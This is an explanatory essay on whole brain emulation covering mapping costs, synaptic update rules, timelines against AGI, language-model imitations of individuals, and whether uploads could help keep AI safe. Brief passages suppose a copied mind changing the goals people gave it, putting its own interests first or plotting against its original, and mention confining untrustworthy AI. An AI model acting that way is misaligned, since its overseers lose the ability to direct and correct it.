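Simulations of a whole human brain exist, but they do not use a human wiring map because there isn't one. The most ambitious is the 86-billion-neuron model already mentioned, which a team at Fudan University ran for about five minutes of biological time. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, describes it in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The activity of the simulated cortex matched the researcher's brain-scan data fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75. But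 the team had adjusted the model to fit such data, and each point in the scan averages over a vast number of neurons, so the match is weak evidence that individual neurons behave correctly.

### How AI made brain maps cheaper

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Twenty electron microscopes would take about five years to image the brain, at a cost of $200–300 million. People would then have to check how software had traced the neurons from slice to slice, which would cost $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

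Schons remembers once finding the idea of brain emulation absurd. In January 2026, Schons estimated that producing a mouse connectome would cost about $100 million and take about five years. This estimate is lower than Wellcome's mainly because proofreading, which made up more than 95% of Wellcome's estimate, has become much easier to automate.

Part of the saving comes from expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, expanding the tissue up to about 20 times in each direction, so that they can trace the neurons with ordinary light microscopes. They can also use antibodies to label the proteins at each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly miss. A modeller needs this information because two synapses of the same shape can contain different receptors and respond differently.

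The non-profit E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by using viruses to make each one produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 262,144 possible combinations. Software can use these to recognise two fragments as the same neuron even when there is a gap between them. In tests, it traced neurons eight times more accurately than when they were labelled with a single colour. The method is less suitable for uploading a person, because the viruses would have to reach neurons throughout the brain while the person was still alive.

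Google Research's PATHFINDER is an AI tool that traces neurons and checks the result. Asimov Press puts its speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, or five years with about 150 checks running in parallel. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, compared with 300 billion for experts working at their pace on the human sample. Even 18 billion hours is practical only if the process is almost fully automated.

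These tools continue an older trend of mapping each neuron with less money and human work. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. In the fly, the human work per neuron fell from 11.2 hours in 2018 to 19 minutes a few years later.

The $100 million estimate depends on methods that nobody has used on anything close to a whole mouse brain. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of tissue, and a mouse brain is over 40,000 times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious than Schons writing alone, and expect a full mouse programme to cost anywhere from $100 million to billions of dollars.

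A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. At Schons's price per cubic millimetre, mapping a human brain would cost around $270 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the mouse budget would pay for developing methods that a human project could reuse.

The analyst who estimated in 2026 how many chips an upload would need also estimated the time and cost of imaging a human brain. Electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy would take about 900,000 machine-years at its present speed, because the best published method needs 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Faster light microscopes exist, but their images are not yet sharp enough. Nobody has built an instrument that combines their speed with the sharpness of expansion microscopy, but one would reduce the time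 to 16,000 machine-years and the cost to about $4 billion.

### Why a perfect map would not be enough

A connectome records how strong each connection was when the animal died. In a living brain those strengths keep changing, and much of learning consists of such changes. A model that can learn has to calculate them:

new strength = old strength + change

The update rule determines how much the strength of a connection changes, based on the activity of the two neurons it joins and the chemicals present. In Shiu's fly model, the change is always zero. If the virtual fly received a shock every time it smelled a certain odour, its neurons would react to each shock, but the model would then return to its earlier state and respond to the next shock in the same way. A human upload of this kind might be able to hold a conversation for a few minutes, but it would form no lasting memories.

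Update rules are hard to discover because imaging synapses in full detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't come back the next day to see how a synapse has changed. The rules also operate on different timescales. Some changes fade within a second, others build up over hours as the cell makes new proteins, and over weeks neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Biologists understand the slow changes least.

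Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines leave the brain's wiring in place but make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep has a similar effect. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The analyst infers that an upload with slightly wrong update rules would start out as a recognisable person, then drift as someone might after years on a strong drug.

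The most direct way to learn the rules for how synapses change is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine what has changed. The analyst estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Researchers would have to do most of this work only once, because people differ far more in their wiring than in how their synapses change.

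Neuroscientists disagree about how much the structure of a dead brain reveals. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, PLOS One, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to emulate it successfully. If structure isn't enough, better microscopes alone will not make uploading possible.

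### Which will come first?

In the same survey, the median estimates for when emulation would arrive were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. An older estimate by Sandberg had a median of 2064 for the first human emulation. Schons is more optimistic, and expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", with the first emulations of flies or fish larvae possible within years.

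Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an emulation. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, so respondents who expected to wait until 2045 were probably thinking of a model that does everything a worm does, including learning. An emulation that walks and feeds could arrive much sooner. The stricter standard matters more for uploading, because a person would want the upload to keep learning and remembering.

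Most forecasts for AGI are earlier than those for human brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. These forecasts use different definitions of AGI, and none of the methods has a long record of success.

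AI's role in its own development is a more current indicator. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers only one company. Other evidence suggests that AI cannot yet replace skilled staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

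Even so, AI is very likely to come first. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while brain emulation probably receives tens of millions. AI developers can test a new idea by running a program, but emulation researchers have to wait for tissue. Emulation could come first only if AI stalled for decades, governments halted AI development, or emulation received funding on a similar scale.

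### What AGI could not speed up

AGI might then finish the work on emulation. It could take over the proofreading, design the experiments and write better simulation software. The analyst nevertheless estimates that the first human emulation would take about another year or more, because several steps depend on chemistry and living cells:

- Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study update rules.
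- Researchers would need to emulate at least one mouse to find out whether their scans capture the right information. Each round of scanning, building and testing would take about two months at best.
- Technicians or robots would have to cut the human brain into about 1.2 million blocks, then embed, swell, stain and image each one. The chemical preparation alone would take several weeks.

More equipment would speed up the imaging. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet, and finishing in three months would take about 64,000. But the main stages have to happen in order. The mouse test means little until researchers have a first version of the update rules. Scanning a person before the mouse test succeeds would be reckless, because the scan destroys the brain and researchers couldn't repeat it if they had missed a protein that turned out to matter.

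The analyst thinks the whole sequence could take six months with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures. It would more likely take over a year, especially if researchers also tested the method on monkeys or waited to see whether an emulated animal stayed normal over time.

The analyst doubts that a superintelligence could avoid these steps by inventing a way to scan a living brain. The scanner would have to extract petabytes of data from structures about 15 nanometres across, deep inside tissue that scatters light, without damaging them. This argument is based on known methods and does not rule out new ones. The time that cells need to grow is a firmer limit, but it applies only if update rules have to come from experiments. If an AI could work out the rules by simulating the molecules in a synapse, it would not need to grow cells in dishes. With current software, though, each simulated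 measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

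## Is brain emulation part of AI development or a separate project?

A working brain emulation would be an artificial intelligence by most definitions, but building one is mainly a job for neuroscientists, who need microscopes and brain tissue rather than the data and chips that AI developers need. Whether emulation is part of AI development therefore depends on whether one classifies it by the product or by the work required to build it. Research meant for uploading could also speed up AI development.

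### Different goals and methods

An upload of an average person would meet Chalmers's definition of human-level AI but not the definition of AGI that Sarma and colleagues use. Theirs requires a system to do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people do. No single person can do that, and neither could an upload of one. A few thousand uploads with different professions might, if they were counted as one system.

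AI developers train artificial neural networks. They start with random connection strengths, give the network data, measure its errors and adjust the strengths to reduce the errors. After enough rounds the network performs well, although nobody chose the final strengths. Emulation researchers instead try to work out the strengths from recordings and scans of an animal's brain. If the resulting model works, it should do whatever the animal could do, including things nobody thought to test.

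In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues compare AI to glass crystals, which sparkle like diamonds, and emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. In practice, modellers often mix the two methods. A scan leaves many of a model's values uncertain, and machine learning is a convenient way to fill them in. Some fly models use the wiring of a real fly, but their builders trained the remaining values until the network could perform a task or match the behaviour of real flies. A network can do either without working as the fly's brain does, so the more of its values come from training, the weaker the case for calling it an emulation.

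The two projects also have different goals. AI companies want systems that do what their users ask, while anyone who wanted to live on as an upload would insist on keeping their own ambitions. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, considers it a drawback of emulation that a copied human mind might change the goals people had given it or put its own interests first. Tim Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, asks who would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that hoped to emigrate to Australia and become a television star.

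Many emulation researchers have neither goal. Zanichelli and colleagues present brain models as tools for studying how diseases arise and how thinking works. They also mention reverse-engineering the brain's evolved solutions to hard computational problems, which would interest AI companies.

### People and money

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The analyst who estimated how many chips an upload would need puts spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year. If emulation gets $20 million a year, AI gets 5,000 to 10,000 times as much.

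Basic neuroscience as a whole is also small by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues put its worldwide funding at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. The analyst suspects this is too low, and estimates $1–2 billion a year for the parts of neuroscience that study how brains compute. Either way, a single AI start-up can now raise a comparable sum. Flourish, which develops AI models inspired by the human brain, raised $500 million in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It aims to build models that use far less power than today's language models, and says a server-grade graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information.

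Investors in AI will therefore pay for knowledge about brains if they expect it to improve AI. Emulation has no comparable backer. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost a few hundred million dollars, and a mouse brain at least $1 billion. For a human brain, they imagine a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies spending $10 billion or more, a decade or more from now. By the analyst's figures, the world spends $10 billion on AI research and development every 18 to 37 days.

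### Why emulation appears on lists of routes to AGI

Writers who list possible routes to AGI often include emulation. Rathi compared it with two others. The first was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every possible environment, which no real computer could run. The second was to build mental faculties such as memory and attention separately and then combine them. Rathi preferred the second, partly because emulation depended on scanners unlikely to exist before the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues treat emulation as a route to AGI that does not depend on advances in machine learning.

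Including emulation in a list of routes to AGI makes sense if the aim is to forecast when AGI will arrive, since any route would do. But the reason Sarma and colleagues give for including it is also a reason to regard it as a separate project, since brain imaging would continue even if machine learning stopped improving.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, treats brain emulations, machine learning systems and neuromorphic systems, whose hardware imitates neurons, as separate types of digital mind. Respondents pointed out that machine learning systems already exist, while past attempts to simulate whole brains had fallen short of their goals. They thought that emulations might never exist, and that if they did, they would probably come in the distant future or after AGI.

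A better reason for counting emulation as AI is that brains have inspired the design of AI systems. The artificial neural network, which dates from 1943, was a simplified model of real neurons. Convolutional networks, which recognise images by looking for small patterns all over a picture, took ideas from the visual system in 1989. But these are the only two of the 20 major AI innovations on the analyst's list that drew heavily on neuroscience. Thirteen did not draw on it in any meaningful way, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even convolutional networks differ from brains, because they use the same connection strengths at every point in the image, and a brain has no obvious way of keeping distant synapses identical.

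Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. In 1988 Richard Sutton published a learning method in which a program compares each prediction of reward with the next one and learns from the difference. It drew on psychology and mathematics. Almost a decade later, biologists found that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way. AI software now traces neurons in brain scans, and machine learning researchers widely use TensorStore, storage software that engineers developed for brain maps, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*.

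### Aeroplanes that do not flap their wings

Tyler compares emulating a brain to building an aeroplane with flapping wings. Engineers learned from birds that flight was possible, but they did not learn to fly by scanning and copying them. Water filters are not copies of kidneys either, and the Hoover Dam is not a copy of a beaver's dam. Tyler argues that it would be strange if machine intelligence were the exception. He does not object to looking to the brain for clues, but he considers it absurd to think that engineers will scan a person's brain and start it up on a computer before they have found an easier way to build an intelligent machine.

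He also criticises the comparison with software emulators, which makes brain emulation look easy. Programmers can run an old game on a new computer by writing an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine. This saves work because the emulator is simpler than the software it runs. Tyler thinks the emulator would be the hard part for a brain, because most of a brain's complexity lies in the cells and the environment, while the large-scale structure largely organises itself as the brain develops.

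One advantage of emulation is that an upload is already educated. Tyler replied that machines could learn quickly if their training data were on the internet, as language models have since done. He also expected the richest organisations to want an enormous, superhuman mind rather than another human-sized one.

The comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds, is a good argument about how AI will arrive. It is a much weaker argument against uploading, because an aeroplane can replace a bird only for someone who wants to fly. Someone who wants to survive through uploading needs a copy of their own brain, and a better machine of a different design would not provide that.

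Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab founded in late 2025, takes its name from the joke about flapping wings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion in October 2026. It is trying to train AI with less data and computing power. Brains need little of either. A child, for example, learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

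### Mandelbaum's argument

Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation was that people could copy a brain without fully understanding it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that this advantage is an illusion, and that emulation is therefore no better a route to superintelligence than its rivals. The argument has five steps:

1. Emulation looks easier than other routes because copying the connectome seems to be enough.
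2. The connectome leaves out chemicals that change how neurons behave, and these chemicals affect the mind.
3. Either the workings that matter to the mind include this chemistry, or part of the mind depends on living tissue and no program can have it.
4. If the chemistry matters, a copy needs far more detail and emulation loses its head start.
5. If living tissue matters, an upload would have no feelings. It might then have no desires either, and so no reason to do any work.

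The evidence for the second step is strong. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can switch a whole circuit on or off. In the roundworm, they act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can make a person sleepy, excited or delirious, probably without altering the connections between neurons.

The second half of the third step relies on what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory of consciousness, whose best-known defender is Ned Block. Most rival theories are functionalist. One holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. Another holds that a mental state is conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, such as those that handle speech and reasoning. A program could in principle meet either condition.

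Block's main argument against such theories uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a signal afterwards told them which row to report, they could name three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. When asked to report as many letters as possible, they still named only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people experienced all twelve letters but could use only a few, so experiencing something must be different from having it available for use. Other philosophers and psychologists dispute this reading. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

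Functionalists can answer that the chemistry is part of the workings an emulation has to copy. Mandelbaum calls this "subneural functionalism" and considers it their best response, but he thinks it ruins the case for emulation. If the copy had to match the brain molecule by molecule, nobody could make one in the foreseeable future.

That conclusion leaves out the possibilities in between. Sandberg and Bostrom did not propose copying only the wiring, and the most detailed of the levels their workshop favoured includes neurotransmitters. But Mandelbaum is right that each added detail requires more time, money and understanding, and nobody knows how many a faithful copy would need.

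The fifth step is the weakest. Suppose the biological theory is true, and an emulation reproduces the firing of every neuron, including the effects of the chemicals. Its simulated nerves would then send its simulated muscles the same signals that the original's nerves would have sent. The upload would go to work and say that it had desires, whether or not it felt anything. It would sit idle only if feelings affected the brain in some way the model had missed, which would make the model inaccurate. Mandelbaum's worry about motivation does apply to an upload made from a connectome alone, which would lack the chemistry of mood and drive.

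### Could emulation research speed up AI?

Partial success in emulation might help AI developers understand how brains learn, long before anyone is uploaded. One critic argues in an online forum post that this makes emulation research harmful. The critic would welcome a finished human emulation but expects AGI to wipe out humanity, and so considers anything that brings AGI closer harmful.

The argument starts from the fact that emulating a brain requires solving many problems. Researchers have to model how a neuron fires, how its synapses change over minutes, and how its genes alter its behaviour over days, among other things. They will solve some of these problems years before others, so they will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent well before they can emulate a person. The critic calls such results "partial brain emulations" and gives the example of a model that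 accurately predicts a single neuron's behaviour over a long period.

A partial emulation is of little use to someone who wants to live on as an upload, but it might be very useful to an AI company, which could combine it with ordinary machine learning and would not need the result to resemble any human being. The critic concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would get stuck in that range.

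The critic does not think researchers could avoid this by copying the brain without trying to understand it, because anyone who can copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex sooner, and other people could use the same tools. Researchers could also leave out the update rules, which AI companies would most like to know. But the resulting emulation would be accurate for perhaps a minute at a time, and the critic doubts it would be more useful than a language model. Secrecy might help, but a project of this size would have to keep its discoveries from leaking for many years.

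An AI safety researcher replied in the comments, agreeing about projects that aim at a full human emulation but defending the mapping of connections. A wiring map records a brain at one moment, so it may help show what an animal knows, but AI developers need to find out how the animal learns something new. The researcher believes that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so small laboratories can study it in small samples, as they have for years. A map of the whole brain would add little to that work.

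The researcher expects whole-brain maps to be more useful for studying innate drives such as loneliness, which depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, biologists would need centuries to describe them all. The critic concedes that a mapping project could not produce an emulation by itself, but is still unsure whether it would help AI developers.

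Another commenter doubted that copying neurons would reveal much about intelligence. AI researchers can already read every value inside a language model, and they still don't understand how it thinks. The critic answered that people could enlarge and train an emulated mouse brain without understanding it.

The analyst who compared the budgets tried to put a number on the effect, and estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research:

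time gained = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the project's share of a year's neuroscience × 1 year

The analyst's central guesses are 3% for the first share and 7% for the second, which multiply to about 0.2% of a year, or 0.8 days. The range is 0.2 to 4 days. To justify the upper end, the analyst imagines a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something AI is missing and so saves five years.

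This calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience and relies on how little AI has gained from neuroscience in the past. The critic agrees that the gains have been small, but thinks this is because brain research has not yet got very far. The analyst and the critic could both be right. For $100 million, researchers might get part of the way to emulating an insect. The critic is worried about a programme big enough to discover how human neurons learn, and the analyst's formula is a poor guide to that.

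Flourish's plans support part of the critic's case. One of its neuroscientists has said that the company wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm", so AI companies evidently would use what emulation researchers learned. But the more such companies spend on finding the algorithm themselves, the less difference the emulation researchers make. The critic accepts that if Flourish or a similar group had already found the algorithm, an emulation project would have few dangerous secrets left to reveal.

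### Imitating a person without a scan

Builders of imitation models pursue the purpose of uploading with the methods of AI. They start with a large language model, which has learned from a large amount of text how people in general write and argue, and then add information about one person. The simplest way is to put this information in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The alternative is fine-tuning, or continuing the model's training on the person's own words or answers.

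The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to reflect the population in age, race, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and views, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To imitate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's entire transcript with each question and told it to answer as the person would.

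The participants and their models then took the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were, since no model could be expected to match them better than they match themselves. The models' answers matched the participants' 69% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result of 85%.

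Random guessing would score 33% on the same scale, so the model's score does not measure how much of a person it has captured. A model that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 percentage points. In games where participants could win money by cooperating or keeping it for themselves, the interviews did not make the predictions measurably more accurate.

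Park and colleagues tested their models with surveys and short games, which leave out most of what would matter to someone hoping for an upload. They did not ask friends or relatives if the model was recognisable as the person, or check whether a model would change over the years as its original did.

A larger test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), gave worse results. Peng, Gui and colleagues built imitation models from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. They compared each person with the matching model on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy, which is 1 when the two answers are identical and falls as they move apart, and correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had models that did so too.

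| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Models given 500 answers were not significantly more accurate, statistically, than models given 14 basic facts. With a correlation of 0.197, the models accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the models stereotyped people and portrayed them as too rational.

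Park and colleagues responded in a revised version of their study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it both interviews and survey answers. They checked whether each simulation resembled the person more than it resembled a generic simulation with no personal information. Simulations given only basic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. Participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time. For survey answers, a good model with enough information does pick up something individual.

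In the money games, still none of the prompted models predicted people's choices better than guessing the group's average every time. A fine-tuned model had a smaller error, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether models could infer personality from a person's writing. Most models' estimates stayed close to the population average. Since most people are near the average, a model can have a low error this way without having learned anything about the individual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

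### What an imitation model lacks

An imitation model has only the information about the person it imitates that its source material contains or implies. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The model had to base its remaining answers on what similar people tend to think, which is often good enough for a survey.

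An average transcript from the 2024 study takes up about 40 kilobytes. The analyst estimates that the state of a brain's synapses would take up 3.5 petabytes, nearly 90 billion times as much. Much of that information may have nothing to do with memory or character, but nobody knows which parts could be left out.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds imitation models from surveys that follow the same people for years, calls every such model "by design a lossy representation". The models are meant to behave as a similar person might have. Market researchers can use such models, but an upload has to reproduce the particular patient, not just someone similar.

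Emulations and imitation models also differ in their internal workings. All 1,052 of Park's original models ran on the same network with the same connection strengths, and only the prompt text changed from person to person. In an emulation, the differences between people would lie in the model itself. A functionalist would have reason to think that an accurate emulation had the patient's mind, but would have no such reason with an imitation model, whose parts work like those of any other language model. An emulation with the right update rules would also keep learning as the person would have, while a model with a fixed transcript lacks the person's way of learning.

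Investors have been more willing to fund imitations of people's behavior than emulations of their brains. The start-up Simile, which grew out of Park's study, raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. That is several times what the whole field of brain emulation probably receives in a year.

The two approaches could eventually be combined. If an emulation existed, engineers could record how it responded to many situations and train a neural network that needs less computing power to respond the same way. The analyst thinks this might work for a few seconds of behaviour at a time, especially if the network could learn from the activity of individual neurons. Reproducing how someone's beliefs and memories develop would be much harder, because engineers might have to run the emulation through years of life to collect the training data.

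## Would uploads make superintelligent AI safer?

Some people want uploading because they are afraid of AI. They expect developers to build a superintelligence that does not care about human survival, and they doubt that anyone will be able to correct it. An upload would start with the values and common sense of a particular person. If it could think faster or better than that person, it might help people keep control of AI.

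### What the uploads would do

The most common proposal is to copy trusted people and have the copies work on AI safety. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes uploading a research team and running it much faster than the rest of humanity. If nobody else could do the same for a while, the team could finish its work without cutting corners to stay ahead of rivals. A writer on an online forum also expects uploads to be cheaper to consult than biological people, which would let AI developers put more decisions to a human judge. Early uploads seem unlikely to be cheaper, because an hour of their thinking would cost at least 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's.

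A more ambitious idea is to turn an upload into a superintelligence by improving it in small steps, checking each time that its values have survived. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that emulation makes this possible because experimenters could access every operation in the mind and make tentative changes, even to what it finds rewarding. But Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. Small chemical changes already alter people's character, and making someone much cleverer is a far larger intervention. Another forum writer worries that, because most changes to a brain make it worse, trial and error would produce many damaged copies, and the uploads most willing to run the experiments would be those least troubled by that.

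An upload might also help an AI learn human values, which nobody has managed to define precisely enough for a machine to follow. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI could work out an upload's goals directly from its brain while the upload corrected any mistakes. The analyst who estimated the cost of running uploads thinks this is probably unnecessary, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and because researchers can interview living people, whereas uploading would kill them. But text and interviews mostly record what people think now, while an emulation could show what someone would conclude after years of reflection. Such a long run is the hardest kind of emulation to get right and to check.

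*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses uploading mainly to show that the alignment problem has a solution. A faster copy of a person would usually want what the person wants, so a more capable mind can in principle share a less capable one's goals. A copy might not, for instance, if the original forced it to work constantly, and it might then plot against them. The paper proposes getting a similar result by training an AI to imitate a person. For this to work, the AI must learn to predict only the person and not the world around them, which would require a very carefully controlled training environment.

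Koene mainly wants human minds to remain able to compete with other kinds of minds. In Koene's view, natural selection applies to every kind of thinking being, and those that can adapt to many environments will eventually occupy most of the space that intelligence fills. Human minds evolved to help genes survive on Earth, but people care more about their own experiences and ideas. Koene therefore argues that people should move their minds to hardware on which those minds can adapt.

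Koene also rejects the main alternative, an AI with a permanently friendly goal, because a machine that can learn and adapt would not keep any goal fixed. People already live among others of similar intelligence without anyone controlling everyone else's goals. Koene calls this a competitive balance and hopes uploading could preserve it in a world with intelligent machines.

Such a balance depends on nobody being vastly more capable than everyone else. Moravec expected AI designed for computers to outcompete uploads unless the uploads became radically unlike humans. Koene warns that human intelligence may be so finely tuned that most modifications would endanger its survival. If both are right, uploads would have to change a great deal to keep up, and most of the changes could destroy them. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that uploading might allow more time for other approaches but would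 not be a lasting solution alone.

### Dalrymple's plan for fast uploads

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, proposed what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it in a 2023 online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. The dialogue's organiser was interested because most plans for AI safety try to make researchers more productive, while this one would "simply" run them faster as uploads.

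The plan relies on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Some are thin enough for a microscope to record the activity of their living cells. Researchers would record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and then train software to predict the recorded activity from the scan. Once the software worked, they could apply it to a scan of a preserved human brain, whose activity nobody could have recorded in such detail.

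Dalrymple also argued that the scan could leave out most of the chemistry inside cells. People react within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for chemicals to travel much farther than the gap at a synapse. Any other signalling that contributes to a quick reaction must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across membranes. The scan would therefore need to capture the synapses and membranes, including the quantity of each important protein in them. Dalrymple thought there was about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle, because nobody knew how to label enough kinds at once.

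A commenter on the dialogue objected that this argument covers only quick reactions, because thinking about a problem for more than five minutes may depend on slower changes in the synapses. The organiser recalled Dalrymple saying that such an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. That would seriously handicap a safety researcher, who has to remember earlier results to plan new experiments.

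Sandberg was more worried about how the project would correct its mistakes. When a model disagrees with real tissue, the fault might lie in the software, the scan, the recording or something nobody thought to measure. A team could adjust the model until it fitted the data but still misrepresented the brain. AI assistants could check for ordinary errors, but Sandberg thought that noticing what was missing would take a deep understanding of the field.

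The organiser suggested a shortcut in which researchers would train a large neural network to predict brain activity the way language models predict text. Thiergart expected this to be feasible with models about the size of GPT-4 or its successor, if researchers could collect enough recordings, but he feared that the network might match the recordings by some inhuman method and then behave unpredictably in a new situation. Dalrymple agreed that this was a big risk. Sandberg replied that a model built to a real brain's structure was more likely to be human than merely "humanish", and that experimenters could test whether its responses had the same causes as a person's.

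Thiergart's worry also applies to any emulation that uses machine learning to fill gaps in the scan. The critic who considers emulation research harmful imagines a model that resembles a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges because it learns differently. The safety argument depends on the upload having a human mind, so the argument weakens with each part that engineers train instead of copy.

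Dalrymple worked out the cost of the microscopes during the conversation:

- The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue elevenfold in each direction increases this to 1.9 cubic metres.
- A microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time.
- Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

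X-rays from particle accelerators could image a brain for about $3 billion, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein. They would be enough only if software could infer the proteins from the shapes of the cells and synapses. Methods have improved since Dalrymple's figures, which amount to six million machine-years of imaging, more than six times the analyst's 2026 estimate for the best published method.

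Dalrymple later ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. It aimed to confine untrustworthy AI and accept only results that came with a proof of safety. He announced his departure in April 2026. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, he now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, mainly because recent AI models have given him answers he considers wise. He admits that he cannot pass this evidence on to anyone else. He would still like to be among the first people uploaded, but he no longer presents uploading as the way to make AI safe.

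### Objections to relying on uploads

The analyst first objects that uploads would come too late, probably a year or more after AGI. By then, AI could do most research far more cheaply than uploads. The 20,000 chips needed for one upload could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading 2026 model. Supporters can answer that the greatest danger may come some time after the first AGI, and that people will want someone they trust to check the AI's work. But biological people could do the checking too, and an early upload's only clear advantage over them would be thinking perhaps five times faster.

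A second objection is that slightly wrong update rules could affect the upload like a drug. The analyst thinks it quite possible that uploading someone would produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

Engineers could limit the damage by restarting the upload from a saved state every evening, before its errors built up. It would then wake each morning with only written notes of what it had done. This might be acceptable for checking documents, but it would suit research that takes months of learning poorly. Friends and colleagues could also test whether the upload still seemed like the person they knew. Sandberg similarly says in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* that people know the signs of a human mind going wrong. They have much less experience judging an AI.

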